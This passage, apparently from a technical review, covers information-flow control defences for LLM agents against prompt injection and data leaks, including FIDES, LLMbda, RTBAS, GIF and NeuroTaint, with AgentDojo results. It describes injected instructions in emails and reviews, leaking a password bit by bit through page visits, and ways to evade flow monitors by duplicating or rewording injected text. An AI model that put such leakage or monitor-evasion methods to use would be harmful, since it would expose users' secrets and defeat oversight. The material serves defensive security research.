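Fields within a message can also differ in trustworthiness. For example, mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, but the sender controls the body of the email. Costa and colleagues let tools attach a label to any part of a structured result, and the label applies to everything inside that part. The application can then show the model the trusted fields and withhold the rest.

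These finer distinctions disappear once the model reads everything together. Its response takes the join of all the labels, unless the application can trace influence through the model more precisely. Microsoft says it may later limit an untrusted label to individual messages, but for now the rest of the run stays untrusted.

Labels on individual arguments avoid part of this problem. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient must be trusted, but the text of the message may come from a web search. This works only if the application fills in the text itself, because if the model reads the search results and writes both the recipient and the message, both arguments become untrusted. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' agent system, lets the model refer to a stored result by name. The application then inserts the result, which keeps its own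 label.

Microsoft has a format for sending such labels through MCP. Its sample call is labeled untrusted and public as a whole, while the message text is labeled trusted and readable by two named users. The labels travel in a metadata field, so older software can ignore them.

A command-line agent also needs labels outside the conversation, because a command can read a file without showing its contents to the model. *Flowsh* gives each command a label that starts with the agent's context label and grows as the command reads files or receives data from the network. It also stores labels with the files the command changes, so an agent that opens one in a new session inherits the restrictions.

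### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

Data can leak even when every label is correct and every call passes its check. Suppose Alex's agent reads a confidential list of upcoming redundancies and finds Marco's name on it. The agent then sends Marco a leaflet about severance pay, which the application attaches directly from a public folder. The leaflet passes the permitted-flow check because it is public, but Marco can guess from receiving it that his name is on the list.

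The list influenced whether the agent sent the message, even though no data flowed directly from the list into the message. Researchers call this an implicit flow. *We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, describes a range of systems between taint tracking, which follows only data flows, and full information-flow control, which also follows the control flows that determine what a program does next.

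Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, defined the property that taint tracking is meant to provide. Costa and colleagues adapt it to agents. Take one particular sequence of tool calls and let $g$ be its effect on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \implies g(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} g(d_2)$$

where $=_{\mathbf{L}}$ means that two data stores agree on everything public. In other words, if the calls stay the same and only the secrets change, the public results must not change. The leaflet passes this test. Given that the agent reads the list and sends the leaflet, the message is the same whatever names are on the list.

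Non-interference is stricter because it does not hold the sequence of calls fixed. Changing a secret must not change anything an outsider can observe, including which calls the agent makes. Sending the leaflet violates non-interference because the agent would not have sent it if the list had contained only other names.

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because they considered non-interference too restrictive. Under non-interference, an agent would have to stop using tools that might write something public after any call that might read a secret. Alex's agent could then not send anyone even a public leaflet for the rest of the session. Web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data in Android apps, made the same compromise.

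The guarantee does not cover what an observer learns from the choice, order or timing of calls, or from the length of network messages. One call may reveal only a yes or no, but an attacker who can influence many calls can extract more. The trusted-action policy limits this leakage if the developer has classified as consequential every call that an outsider can observe.

### The LLMbda calculus

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) chose a form of non-interference instead. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. It is based on the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions that theorists use in proofs, and adds commands to send a message to a model, receive its response, clear the conversation, or try something in a temporary copy of the conversation. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation.

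LLMbda also keeps a program-counter label, which covers the decisions that led the program to its current step. If a secret determines which branch of a program runs, everything the program produces in that branch is secret too. Code that a model writes after reading a secret starts with the same restriction. Marco's leaflet would therefore carry the label of the redundancy list, and a check on the mail tool could stop it from being sent.

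A monitor that tracks only the steps a program executes can miss a leak. Suppose a program changes a public variable only when a secret condition is false. When the condition is true, the program skips the change and the monitor leaves the variable labelled public, but its unchanged value reveals the secret. Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks labels through code written by a model. LLMbda avoids it by stopping a program before it can alter a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

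Stopping a program can itself reveal something, so the guarantee allows for runs that do not finish. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the distributions of what an observer may see under two different secrets. Garby and colleagues proved that

$$\Delta(\mu, \nu) \le \frac{\text{div}(\mu) + \text{div}(\nu)}{2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the statistical distance between the distributions and $\text{div}$ is the probability that a run does not finish, for example because a check stopped it. If every run finishes, the distributions are identical. If 2 per cent of runs fail under one secret and 4 per cent under the other, the distance is at most 0.03.

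These small leaks can add up over repeated attempts. CaMeL retries failed programs from a loop outside its tracked code, and Garby and colleagues explain how that loop could leak a whole secret one bit at a time. Their own test agent, Randori, tests its program on artificial data until it works and only then uses the real tools.

Garby and colleagues proved the guarantee in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The guarantee covers every program in LLMbda, including code that a model generates during a run. They also proved that endorsing untrusted data cannot weaken the protection of secrets. In one of their examples, a model sorts an email into a fixed set of categories, and the program endorses only the category. With eight categories, an attacker who controls the email can pass on at most three bits.

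The Randori evaluation used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in the data agents read. It combined 16 tasks with nine attacks, three repetitions and three models (GPT-5.2 from late 2025, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5). The attack succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's program had endorsed the new contents. Without the endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate task failed.

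Some attacks failed for reasons other than label checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in the program for the user's task. Randori writes that program before it sees untrusted data, which generally stops such attacks without any label checks.

Without attacks, Randori completed 75 per cent of the tasks with GPT-5.2, compared with 37.5 per cent for CaMeL with its policies switched on. The comparison is rough because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and the test had only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are wide. The formal guarantee assumes that the developer labels every source correctly and puts a check at every sensitive sink. It also treats all data sources as part of the program, but a real agent exchanges data with mail servers and websites that the proof does not cover.

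## How can a label be followed through a language model?

The safe rule, which FIDES follows, is to label everything a model writes with the join of all the labels in its context. If a stranger's email is in the context when a model writes a summary, any word of the email may have affected any word of the summary, and the summary doesn't show whether it did. A developer who wants a less restrictive label has to find out which inputs affected the output.

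Searching the output for text from the input isn't enough to follow a label through a model, because models often change what they pass on. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user query placed in three prompts. Translating the query into French keeps its meaning but changes the words, rating its sentiment from 1 to 5 leaves only a digit, and writing Python code to answer it turns it into a program. An input can also affect which tool the agent calls without appearing in the call, as when the redundancy list led Alex's agent to send Marco a leaflet.

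The safe rule avoids these problems but causes label creep, in which restrictive labels spread steadily until they block harmless work. Researchers have instead tried several ways to estimate which inputs actually influenced an output. The safety of each method depends mainly on what happens when its estimate is wrong.

### Choosing the inputs before the model answers

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, estimate which inputs mattered and then have the model answer again using only those. In one example, an assistant looks up the population of New York. The search returns a trusted page that says 8.4 million and an untrusted page that says about 8 million. Under the safe rule, the answer is untrusted, although the trusted page was enough to produce it.

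Their system first runs the model on both pages and gets an answer, $y$. It then calculates how likely the model would have been to write that answer from the trusted page alone. It measures this by perplexity, which is 1 if the model was certain of every token and rises as the model becomes less certain. For a question $x$, a set of documents $C$ and an answer of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid C) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, C, y_{<i})\right)^{-1/n}$$

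Let $C_{L'}$ be the documents that a less restrictive label $L'$ allows. The system accepts $L'$ if leaving out the rest raises the perplexity by no more than a tolerance $\lambda$:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid C_{L'}) - \text{PPL}(y \mid C) \le \lambda$$

The agent tests used a tolerance of 0.2, so an answer with a perplexity of 1.1 given both pages passes if its perplexity is at most 1.3 given only the trusted page. If the answer passes, the system discards it, runs the model again on only the trusted page, and returns the new answer with a trusted label.

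The second run keeps the label correct even if the estimate was wrong. The new answer may be worse, but it contains nothing from the untrusted page because the model did not see that page when writing it. This is true even if the page contains a prompt injection. The guarantee holds only if every document was correctly labelled before the run. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label.

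The excluded documents can still affect which label the system chooses. If the system releases a public answer only when a secret document turns out not to matter, anyone who receives that answer can infer that the document did not matter. With two labels, each query reveals at most one bit, but an outsider who can trigger many queries could learn more. This leak is an implicit flow, like Marco's leaflet, and regenerating the text does not remove it.

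Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, a model family from 2023. In one test, each question came with 14 separately labelled documents of invented personal details, giving $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ possible sets of labels. The search found exactly the right set for 86 per cent of the questions with either model. Asking the model which documents it had used gave the right set for only 2 per cent of the questions with the smaller model and 13 per cent with the larger one.

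The results were weaker for news articles. Of 3,465 questions, 647 could have had a less restrictive label. With the smaller model, the search found that label for 57 per cent of the 647, and with the larger model for 39 per cent. In these two tests the researchers gave the search a correct answer to start from, so the tests measured only the search, not the whole system.

The test closest to real use had 40 short agent conversations, and the search started from the model's own answer. A better label was possible in 20 of the conversations, and the search found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. The regenerated answers were also slightly closer to the reference answers than the originals.

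The number of extra model calls depends on how many labels there are. With only "trusted" and "untrusted", the system needs one comparison and one new answer. With many unranked labels, the number of comparisons can grow exponentially with the number of documents. If the answer is already set to go to a tool that requires trusted data, the application can skip the search and retrieve only trusted documents.

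*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to every step of an agent. The system divides the conversation into labelled regions, which can be smaller than a message. Before each step, a screener marks the regions that the step depends on, and the system joins their labels. It then masks every region that the joined label does not cover, and the model proposes a tool call from the rest. If the tool's policy doesn't accept the joined label, the user has to confirm the call.

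For example, a user may ask an agent to look up a cake recipe and buy the special ingredients. The purchase depends on an untrusted web page, so the user has to confirm it. If the user then asks for a hotel booking, the screener can leave the recipe page out of the model's input, so the booking can go ahead without confirmation.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first is a separate language model that reads the conversation and lists the regions the next step needs. The second has the agent's model draft its next step, then runs the conversation and the draft through a small open model to measure its attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. A small neural network uses those weights to predict whether each region is needed, and it was right 81 per cent of the time on test data.

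That accuracy would be far too low for a filter that had to recognise attacks, but here a mistake causes a needless confirmation or hides something the agent needed. Untrusted text still cannot reach a call labelled trusted. However, once the screener marks one untrusted page as relevant, the mask leaves other untrusted pages with the same label visible too. An injection in a hotel review could then change what the agent buys, unless the user declines to confirm the purchase.

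RTBAS treats regions without a label as trusted and public, so forgetting to label a region leaves it unprotected. The published pseudocode also passes the unmasked conversation to the step that writes the agent's reply to the user. This is probably a mistake, since definitions elsewhere in the paper give that step the masked conversation, but a developer who copied the pseudocode would lose the guarantee for replies.

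Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 629 attack cases from AgentDojo. RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. In one further case, the injected text was in a passage labelled as the user's own, so RTBAS did not track it. Under attack, the agent lost less than 1 per cent of its task success with the model-based screener and 3 per cent with the attention-based one. Without attacks, the losses were 10 and 7.4 per cent respectively.

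The test refused doubtful calls instead of asking a user, so the agent might complete more tasks with an attentive user to approve calls. The refusals particularly affected tasks in the messaging service Slack, many of which require acting on untrusted web pages. The agent completed only 22 per cent of the Slack tasks with the model-based screener and 33 per cent with the attention-based one.

A second test had 37 tasks involving private data, such as flight bookings and payments. An agent that asked for confirmation before every call interrupted the user needlessly in 11 of them. With the model-based screener this fell to 3, and with the attention-based one to 6. Each screener also failed to ask in 4 cases where it should have. Because of the masking, those misses should mean that the agent lacked data it needed, not that it leaked the data. (The paper's written definitions of these two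 error rates are swapped, but its table and discussion fit the counts given here.)

Screening roughly doubled the cost of AgentDojo's banking tasks, from 1.5 cents to about 3 cents each. The average time rose from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 with the attention-based screener and 9.7 with the model-based one.

### Measuring influence inside the model

Attention weights show which tokens a model attended to, which is only indirect evidence of what changed its output. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct measure, Geometric Information Flow, which calculates how much the probabilities of the next token would change if a passage of the prompt changed slightly.

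A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. GIF considers small random changes to the embeddings of one passage, with variance $\tau$, while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. Two matrices describe the effect. The Jacobian $J$ gives the resulting change in the model's internal state, and $W$ converts that state into a score for each possible next token. A third matrix, $F$, gives the effect of those scores on the token probabilities $p$:

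$$M = J^\top W^\top F W J, \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

$M$ therefore records how visible each small change to the passage would be in the next token. GIF summarises it as a single number:

$$\text{GIF} = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det(I + \tau M)$$

GIF attributes zero bits of flow to a passage if no small change to the passage would have a first-order effect on the output. In the paper's example, a hiring agent reads a CV that contains a hidden instruction and recommends the candidate, contrary to the employer's criteria. Of the flow into the recommendation, GIF attributes 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

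Štorek and colleagues proved in Lean that this number does not underestimate the true flow when the changes are small enough. Let $U$ be the random change to the passage and $Y$ the next token. The information that $Y$ reveals about $U$ satisfies

$$I(U;Y) \le \text{GIF} + o(\tau)$$

where $o(\tau)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$. The proof assumes that the model behaves smoothly near the actual prompt. An attacker is not limited to small changes, however. They can replace one sentence with another, and the proof says nothing about how the output would differ then.

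Because of how $F$ is defined, the measured flow can be small even when the real dependence is large. If only two next tokens are possible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the sensitivity is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.001 when one has a probability of 99.9 per cent. So, other things being equal, an instruction that makes the model almost certain to comply can score roughly 250 times lower than one that gives it a 50 per cent chance of complying. A fixed limit in bits would therefore be unreliable. Ranking passages by their influence on the same token is less affected, because high certainty lowers all their scores together.

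Calculating $M$ in full takes too long for a large model, so the system estimates the sum of its diagonal from a few random probes. This sum, multiplied by $\tau/2$, is an upper bound on the GIF score. The estimate needs at least $2 + 4/(\varepsilon\sqrt{\delta})$ probes to be within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the right value with probability $1-\delta$. For example, it needs 82 probes to be within 50 per cent with a 1 per cent chance of failure. In a test on 150 tokens, a single probe produced nearly the same ranking as the exact calculation, with a rank correlation of 0.957.

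Štorek and colleagues first tested whether the ranking picks out the right text. They used six open models, including Gemma 4, and three benchmarks: AgentDojo and MSB for prompt injection, and AgentDAM for leaks of private data. For each run, they counted how many of the most influential tokens belonged to the injected instruction or the private data, which the benchmarks identify. They then measured how well this count separated violations from harmless runs, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

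With the 50 most influential tokens, GIF averaged 0.91 on AgentDojo, compared with 0.84 for a reimplementation of RTBAS's attention method. With only the top five, GIF averaged 0.75 and the attention method 0.56. On Gemma 4, however, the attention method scored higher on AgentDojo with 50 tokens, reaching 0.94 compared with GIF's 0.80. These figures do not measure how well RTBAS works as a defence, because the comparison leaves out the masking that makes its screener's mistakes tolerable.

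GIF was weaker on private data, with an average score of 0.75. The paper describes GIF's recall as near-perfect, but at that score a threshold that caught 99 per cent of leaks would also flag at least 24 per cent of the harmless runs. In this test, the researchers also told the system which tokens were private.

The ranking cannot show whether an influence is harmful, because some influence is intended, such as that of a recipe on a shopping list. In a second test, a language model therefore received the user's task, the proposed action and the one to three most influential passages, and decided whether to allow the action. With this selection instead of the whole run, the F1 score of the small model Qwen 3 8B rose by 9 to 12 per cent. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations found. With three passages, Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo and MSB at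 less than an eightieth of the cost.

The method needs access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI do not offer for their closed models. Štorek and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could do the analysis for one 200 times larger, changing F1 by at most 0.7 points. This makes GIF usable with closed models, but the proof then applies to the small model, not the one that chose the action.

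### Model calls in program code

A developer can also look for dangerous flows before an application runs. Static taint analysis reads a program's source code and follows data from one function to the next, using a summary of how each function's output depends on its inputs. It has no such summary for a call to a language model. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a program puts a user's question into a prompt, the model writes a database query, and the program runs it. An analysis that stops at the model call misses the flow from the question to the query, while one that treats every model output as tainted produces many false alarms.

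Xu and colleagues built summaries from 4,154 public Python files. GPT-5.2 located the model calls, filled each variable in the prompt with a plausible value and generated an output. This produced 9,083 input-output pairs. They sorted the pairs into 24 categories by how much of the input survived in the output: its exact wording, its meaning, a summary, a single signal such as a score, or nothing. The categories also distinguish prose from structured data and code, because a paraphrase that is harmless in a sentence may be dangerous in a database query.

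GPT-5.2 also assigned the categories. Its agreement with the human reviewers' consensus, corrected for chance, was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The analysis predicts whether taint passes through a call by filtering the inputs by category and then having a language model check the result. It reached an F1 of 0.923 on 353 expert-annotated pairs from 62 files with sensitive operations. Four categories in which none of the input survives accounted for nearly all the inputs that did not carry taint. Xu and colleagues also tried the method on six known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework written in another programming language, and say the results confirm it.

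The method is safe only if a call treats future inputs like the example. This is a reasonable assumption for ordinary data, but not for data an attacker controls. For example, if a prompt includes a product name that the model normally ignores, the analysis would stop tracking the name, but an attacker who can register a product could put an instruction in its name. The categories can help a developer decide which code to review first, but they do not justify removing an untrusted label while the application is running.

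### Reconstructing a flow after the run

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, analyse an agent's log after it has finished. Their system, NeuroTaint, reports which source influenced which sink, but it cannot stop a call that has already happened. It looks for three kinds of flow:

- **Content:** text from the source reaches the sink, possibly reworded.
- **Influence on a decision:** the source changes whether the agent calls the sink, or how, without its text appearing in the call.
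- **Reuse through memory:** the agent stores the text and uses it in a later session.

NeuroTaint records an agent's run as a provenance graph. Each node is a tool call with its arguments and session, and each connection carries a label identifying the original source. Labels stay with text that the agent writes to memory. When the agent calls a sink, the graph shows which sources could have reached it.

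For each source, NeuroTaint first looks for the source's content in the sink's arguments. It searches for a unique marker it added to the source text, then for shared sequences of characters, then for similar meaning. To compare meanings, it uses a small model to convert both texts into vectors and measures the angle between them. It repeats this comparison on short sections of the source, because one injected paragraph hardly affects the vector for a long web page.

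If NeuroTaint finds no matching content, it tests whether the source influenced the agent's decision. Cai and colleagues count a source as influential if replacing its text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", would stop the agent from making the same call. One of their examples describes running the agent again on the changed context, but their published prompt instead shows a language model the original and changed contexts and asks it to predict whether the agent would still make the call. That prediction can be wrong, and its confidence score is the model's own estimate.

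Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Information actually flows from the source to the sink in half of the scenarios. The agent used gpt-4.1-mini, a model from 2025, and ran each scenario five times. NeuroTaint reached an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline that Cai and colleagues call FIDES. The table shows how many scenarios each system flagged.

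| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Information flows to the sink** | | | |
| Copied or nearly copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Small part of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Influence on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Reuse across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Trusted or unlabelled source | 10 | 10 | 1 |
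| Borderline similarity in meaning | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **No flow to the sink** | | | |
| Source and sink both present | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Source and output on the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Output explained by general knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Other harmless runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the output merely covered the same topic. An office assistant handles many documents about the same project, so this error could be common in practice, even though it barely affects the overall score.

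NeuroTaint's recall fell with newer agent models. With Claude Opus 4.6, it flagged 55 per cent of the scenarios designed to contain a flow, down from 94 per cent with gpt-4.1-mini. NeuroTaint may have missed more flows, or fewer flows may have occurred because a stronger model can ignore the injected text and never call the sink. The benchmark labels scenarios rather than individual runs, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per run, and each removal test used 457 tokens.

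The baseline's score is weak evidence about the published version of FIDES. Cai and colleagues describe the baseline as a system that looks for known paths from a source tool to a sink tool, and say that it cannot detect influence on a decision. The published version puts its context label on every later tool call, so it covers calls the agent chose because of an untrusted search result, without having to identify that result as the cause.

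The baseline's results confirm the mismatch. On four of the frameworks, it flagged none of the 80 scenarios, although 40 contained a real flow. Cai and colleagues gave it the same list of sources and sinks as NeuroTaint, so a context label should have caught flows within a session. Their version also loses its labels when a session ends, whereas the published design labels stored data.

A system that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be

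$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

which is better than the baseline's 0.522. Published FIDES would probably come closer to this result, with few missed flows and many false alarms. NeuroTaint would still score much higher, because the benchmark rewards identifying what actually flowed. FIDES does not attempt this. Its label means that the source could have influenced the call, which is all it needs to know to block the call in time.

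### What an attacker gains from knowing the estimator

If the labels and checks are in place, an attacker gains little from knowing exactly how FIDES works. The attacker can still cause inconvenience with text that makes later actions untrusted. The protection comes from over-approximation, which includes every input that could have mattered, even if some did not.

Siddiqui and colleagues' method preserves most of this protection because the model answers again from only the permitted inputs. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add distracting text that prevents the system from finding a better label, which makes the answer less useful but leaves its label correct. With RTBAS, an attacker could try to make the screener treat a malicious page as relevant. The agent could then propose the attacker's action, but the label check would still require the user's approval,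 which the attacker might obtain by deception.

The risk is greater when an estimate decides whether to release something the model has already written. The language model that makes the decision may never see a malicious passage if GIF ranks it too low, but when the ranking is right, that model reads the attacker's text and may be susceptible to injection. The attacker can also practise in advance on small public models, because they give similar rankings to large ones. GIF's evaluation did not include an attacker who adapts to the estimator.

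NeuroTaint removes one source at a time, so an attacker could evade it by putting the same instruction in two documents. When NeuroTaint removes either one, the other remains, so the judge may correctly predict that the agent would still make the call, and NeuroTaint would attribute the call to neither document. Siddiqui and colleagues' search is less vulnerable to this because it leaves out all the documents above a given label together. The attacker could also reword text until it falls below NeuroTaint's similarity threshold, using the same public comparison model to check. Cai and colleagues' tests cover reworded text, but not text adjusted to evade NeuroTaint.

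A developer can use a statistical estimate of influence without relying on it for security. An investigator can use it to find the email behind a suspicious call, and a user can use it to see which passage to read before approving a call. A developer can also use it to choose the inputs for a second run. Siddiqui and colleagues note that other ways of estimating influence could replace their own search, so a developer could select documents with GIF and have the model answer again from those alone. A bad selection would produce a poor answer, but the answer's label would still be correct.

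## How can an application use untrusted text without restricting everything that follows?

Suppose Alex asks an agent to go through the morning's mail, pay an invoice that the finance team has approved, and invite some colleagues to a meeting. If the agent starts with the mail and one message comes from a stranger, the context becomes untrusted. The trusted-action policy then blocks the payment and the invitation, although neither involves the stranger. If the agent had gone through the mail last, it could have done all three tasks.

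This is label creep, and it happens because the join can tighten the context label but never relax it. Confidential data has a similar effect. Under the permitted-flow policy, an agent that has read a salary file can no longer post in a public channel, even to announce a room change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the end state "label explosion", where every piece of data carries every label and the policy engine can no longer distinguish one flow from another.

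Methods that estimate influence can remove some of these labels after the model has read the text. One such method, *Sightline* (2026), removed half of the unnecessary labels on an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, but missed a real flow in 3.9 per cent of the agent's runs. FIDES acts earlier by keeping restricted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

### Hiding results in variables

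FIDES builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes the pattern as splitting an agent into a privileged model, which has tools but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model, which processes untrusted data without tools. An injection in an email can still fool the quarantined model, but that model can only produce text.

The two models share a store of variables, which the application keeps outside the privileged (or main) model's context. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part, $\ell_v$, with the label of the context, $\ell_c$. A part goes into the context as usual if

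$$\ell_v \sqsubseteq \ell_c$$

because reading it would not change the context label. Otherwise FIDES stores the part under a new name and gives the main model only the name. After a mailbox search, the main model might see the sender's address, which the mail server has authenticated, next to a name such as `read_emails_0.subject`. The name identifies the tool and the field, so the main model knows that the variable holds a subject line without reading it.

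The main model uses the hidden text by putting the variable's name in a tool call. Just before the call runs, the application replaces the name with the stored text, which carries its own label.

FIDES hides content from the main model only when reading it would make the context's label more restrictive. If the context is already untrusted, another untrusted web page doesn't change the integrity label, so the main model reads the page directly.

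Costa and colleagues give the main model two tools for when it needs information from a hidden variable. The first, `inspect`, puts the variable's text into the context, which then takes on the text's label for the rest of the session. The second, `query_llm`, sends the text and a question to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable. That variable's label is the join of the context label and the labels of the variables the quarantined model read. The answer enters the main model's context only if the main model calls `inspect` on the new variable.

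Microsoft's Agent Framework hides untrusted results from the main model by default, and its quarantined model answers one question at a time. According to Microsoft, hiding saves the main model from processing long untrusted documents, but it also requires a second model call and makes the main model work from summaries. A developer can turn hiding off and rely on the policy checks alone.

Other designs differ in what each model may do. In CaMeL, as Kolluri and colleagues describe it, the plan cannot depend on tool results. FIDES lets the main model read a result, subject to the restrictions that follow. *Language-Based Agent Control* allows the helper model to have tools, because label checks restrict those tools once the helper has read something untrusted.

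### Three email tasks

Costa and colleagues work through three tasks, treating a tool call as safe if the model chose it using only trusted inputs. This rule covers the choice of call, so the text inside a message may still be untrusted.

In the first task, the user asks the agent to read the top three emails and forward them to someone on Slack. An ordinary agent reads the emails and then writes a call to the messaging tool, which breaks the rule because the emails are in its context when it writes the call. With variables, the main model requests three emails, receives only the name `read_emails_0`, and passes that name to the messaging tool as the message. The user's request already specified the tool and the recipient, so the model didn't need to read the emails.

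The second task is to send a summary of the emails instead of the emails themselves. If the main model reads the emails with `inspect`, the later call to send the summary breaks the rule again. The main model therefore passes `read_emails_0` to the quarantined model with a request for a summary. It receives only the name `query_llm_0`, which it uses to send the summary, so the context label does not change.

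The summary can still be wrong. A hostile email might contain instructions for the quarantined model to return nothing, praise a product, or include a link to the attacker's website. Under the policy that Costa and colleagues used for email and chat in their tests, an agent could still send a message containing an untrusted link if it had made the decision to send in a trusted context. To prevent this, a developer has to check the message as well as the decision.

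In the third task, the agent should create a calendar event, but only if one of the emails asks for a meeting. Its next step now depends on what the emails contain, so passing names around is not enough. FIDES handles it in five steps:

1. The main model requests the three emails and receives a variable name.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting, and specifies that the answer must be a Boolean, meaning true or false.
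3. It reveals that answer with `inspect`.
4. If the answer is true, it asks the quarantined model to extract the details of the meeting into a new variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The main model's context now contains one fact from untrusted text. Strictly speaking, this makes the context untrusted, so the original rule would block the calendar tool. Costa and colleagues propose a less strict policy that accepts an untrusted Boolean, on the grounds that a single true or false is unlikely to carry an injection.

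They call the first two tasks "data independent" and the third "data dependent". A task is data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains. Hiding the data from the main model can handle forwarding on its own, and adding a quarantined model makes summaries possible too. In data-dependent tasks, some information has to reach the main model, so the developer has to decide how much.

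### Why a yes-or-no answer is safer than free text

An attacker who takes over the quarantined model can make it write anything, including a new injection addressed to the main model. If the main model reads free-text answers, that injection still reaches it. If the quarantined model can only answer "true" or "false", the attacker can make it give the wrong answer but cannot use it to tell the main model where to send the mailbox.

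FIDES records this difference by adding a type to each label. The types have an order based on how much information they can carry:

$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum} \sqsubseteq \text{string}$$

An enum is a fixed list of options, such as "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" and "forward the email". A policy can allow an untrusted Boolean for a calendar event but block an untrusted string.

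Instructing the quarantined model to return a Boolean does not guarantee that it will, so software must enforce the limit. Costa and colleagues use constrained decoding, in which the software running the model permits only tokens that fit the required format. For a Boolean, code that rejects every answer except "true" and "false" would also work.

Some versions of the design don't let the main model read longer results. In a reimplementation that *MAS-Guard* (2026) used for comparison, the main model can see only Booleans and options from a fixed list, and longer results stay hidden until an authorised step delivers them. This prevents the main model from reading untrusted text through `inspect`, but it also means the agent cannot follow instructions in a document even when the user wants it to.

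Even a yes-or-no answer can do a lot of harm if an important action depends on it. In one published example, a user asks FIDES to check the reviews of a hotel in Paris and book it if its rating is above 4. The main model sees only a Boolean from the reviews before making the reservation. Someone who plants text in the reviews might change that Boolean and cause an unwanted booking, but could not use it to choose another hotel or send the user's card details elsewhere. For each question, the developer has to consider what would happen if an attacker chose the answer.

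### How small answers add up

If the main model receives $k$ answers, each from a list of $n$ options, there are $n^k$ possible sequences of answers. The most information they can carry is therefore

$$\log_2(n^k) = k\log_2 n \text{ bits}$$

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so ten of them carry at most 10 bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Ten answers, each chosen from a list of three, carry at most 15.8 bits. If the lists have different lengths, the developer finds the maximum by adding the base-2 logarithms of those lengths. A yes-or-no query that can also fail has three outcomes, so it can carry at most 1.58 bits.

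The fixed format stops helping once the main model receives enough answers. Suppose the main model needs a name from an email and gets it one letter at a time, with each answer limited to one of 26 letters. Twenty such answers can carry 94 bits, and the main model has in effect read twenty letters of free text, which an attacker could use for a short instruction.

The same calculation applies to secrets. A password of 12 characters, each chosen at random from a set of 64, contains $12 \times 6 = 72$ bits. An agent might ask the quarantined model a question about the file containing the password, then open one of eight public web pages depending on the answer. Whoever runs those pages learns up to 3 bits from each visit, so 24 visits could be enough to recover the password.

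The type labels in FIDES do not record how many answers have been revealed. The join of two Booleans is another Boolean, so a context with a hundred revealed Boolean answers has the same type label as a context with one. A policy that accepts untrusted Booleans would accept either. A developer who wants to limit the total information revealed needs a separate counter that increases by $\log_2 n$ bits after each answer with $n$ possible values, and the application must stop revealing answers when the counter reaches a budget.

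*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a budget of this kind for data leaving an agent. The monitor labels sensitive values when they enter and searches outgoing data for them. It also keeps a running total of how much information the outgoing data could carry, because the search may not recognise every encoding.

### What the FIDES evaluation found

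Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. They used GPT-4o as both the main and the quarantined model, ran everything five times, and repeated the task-completion tests with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions for the agent to call them.

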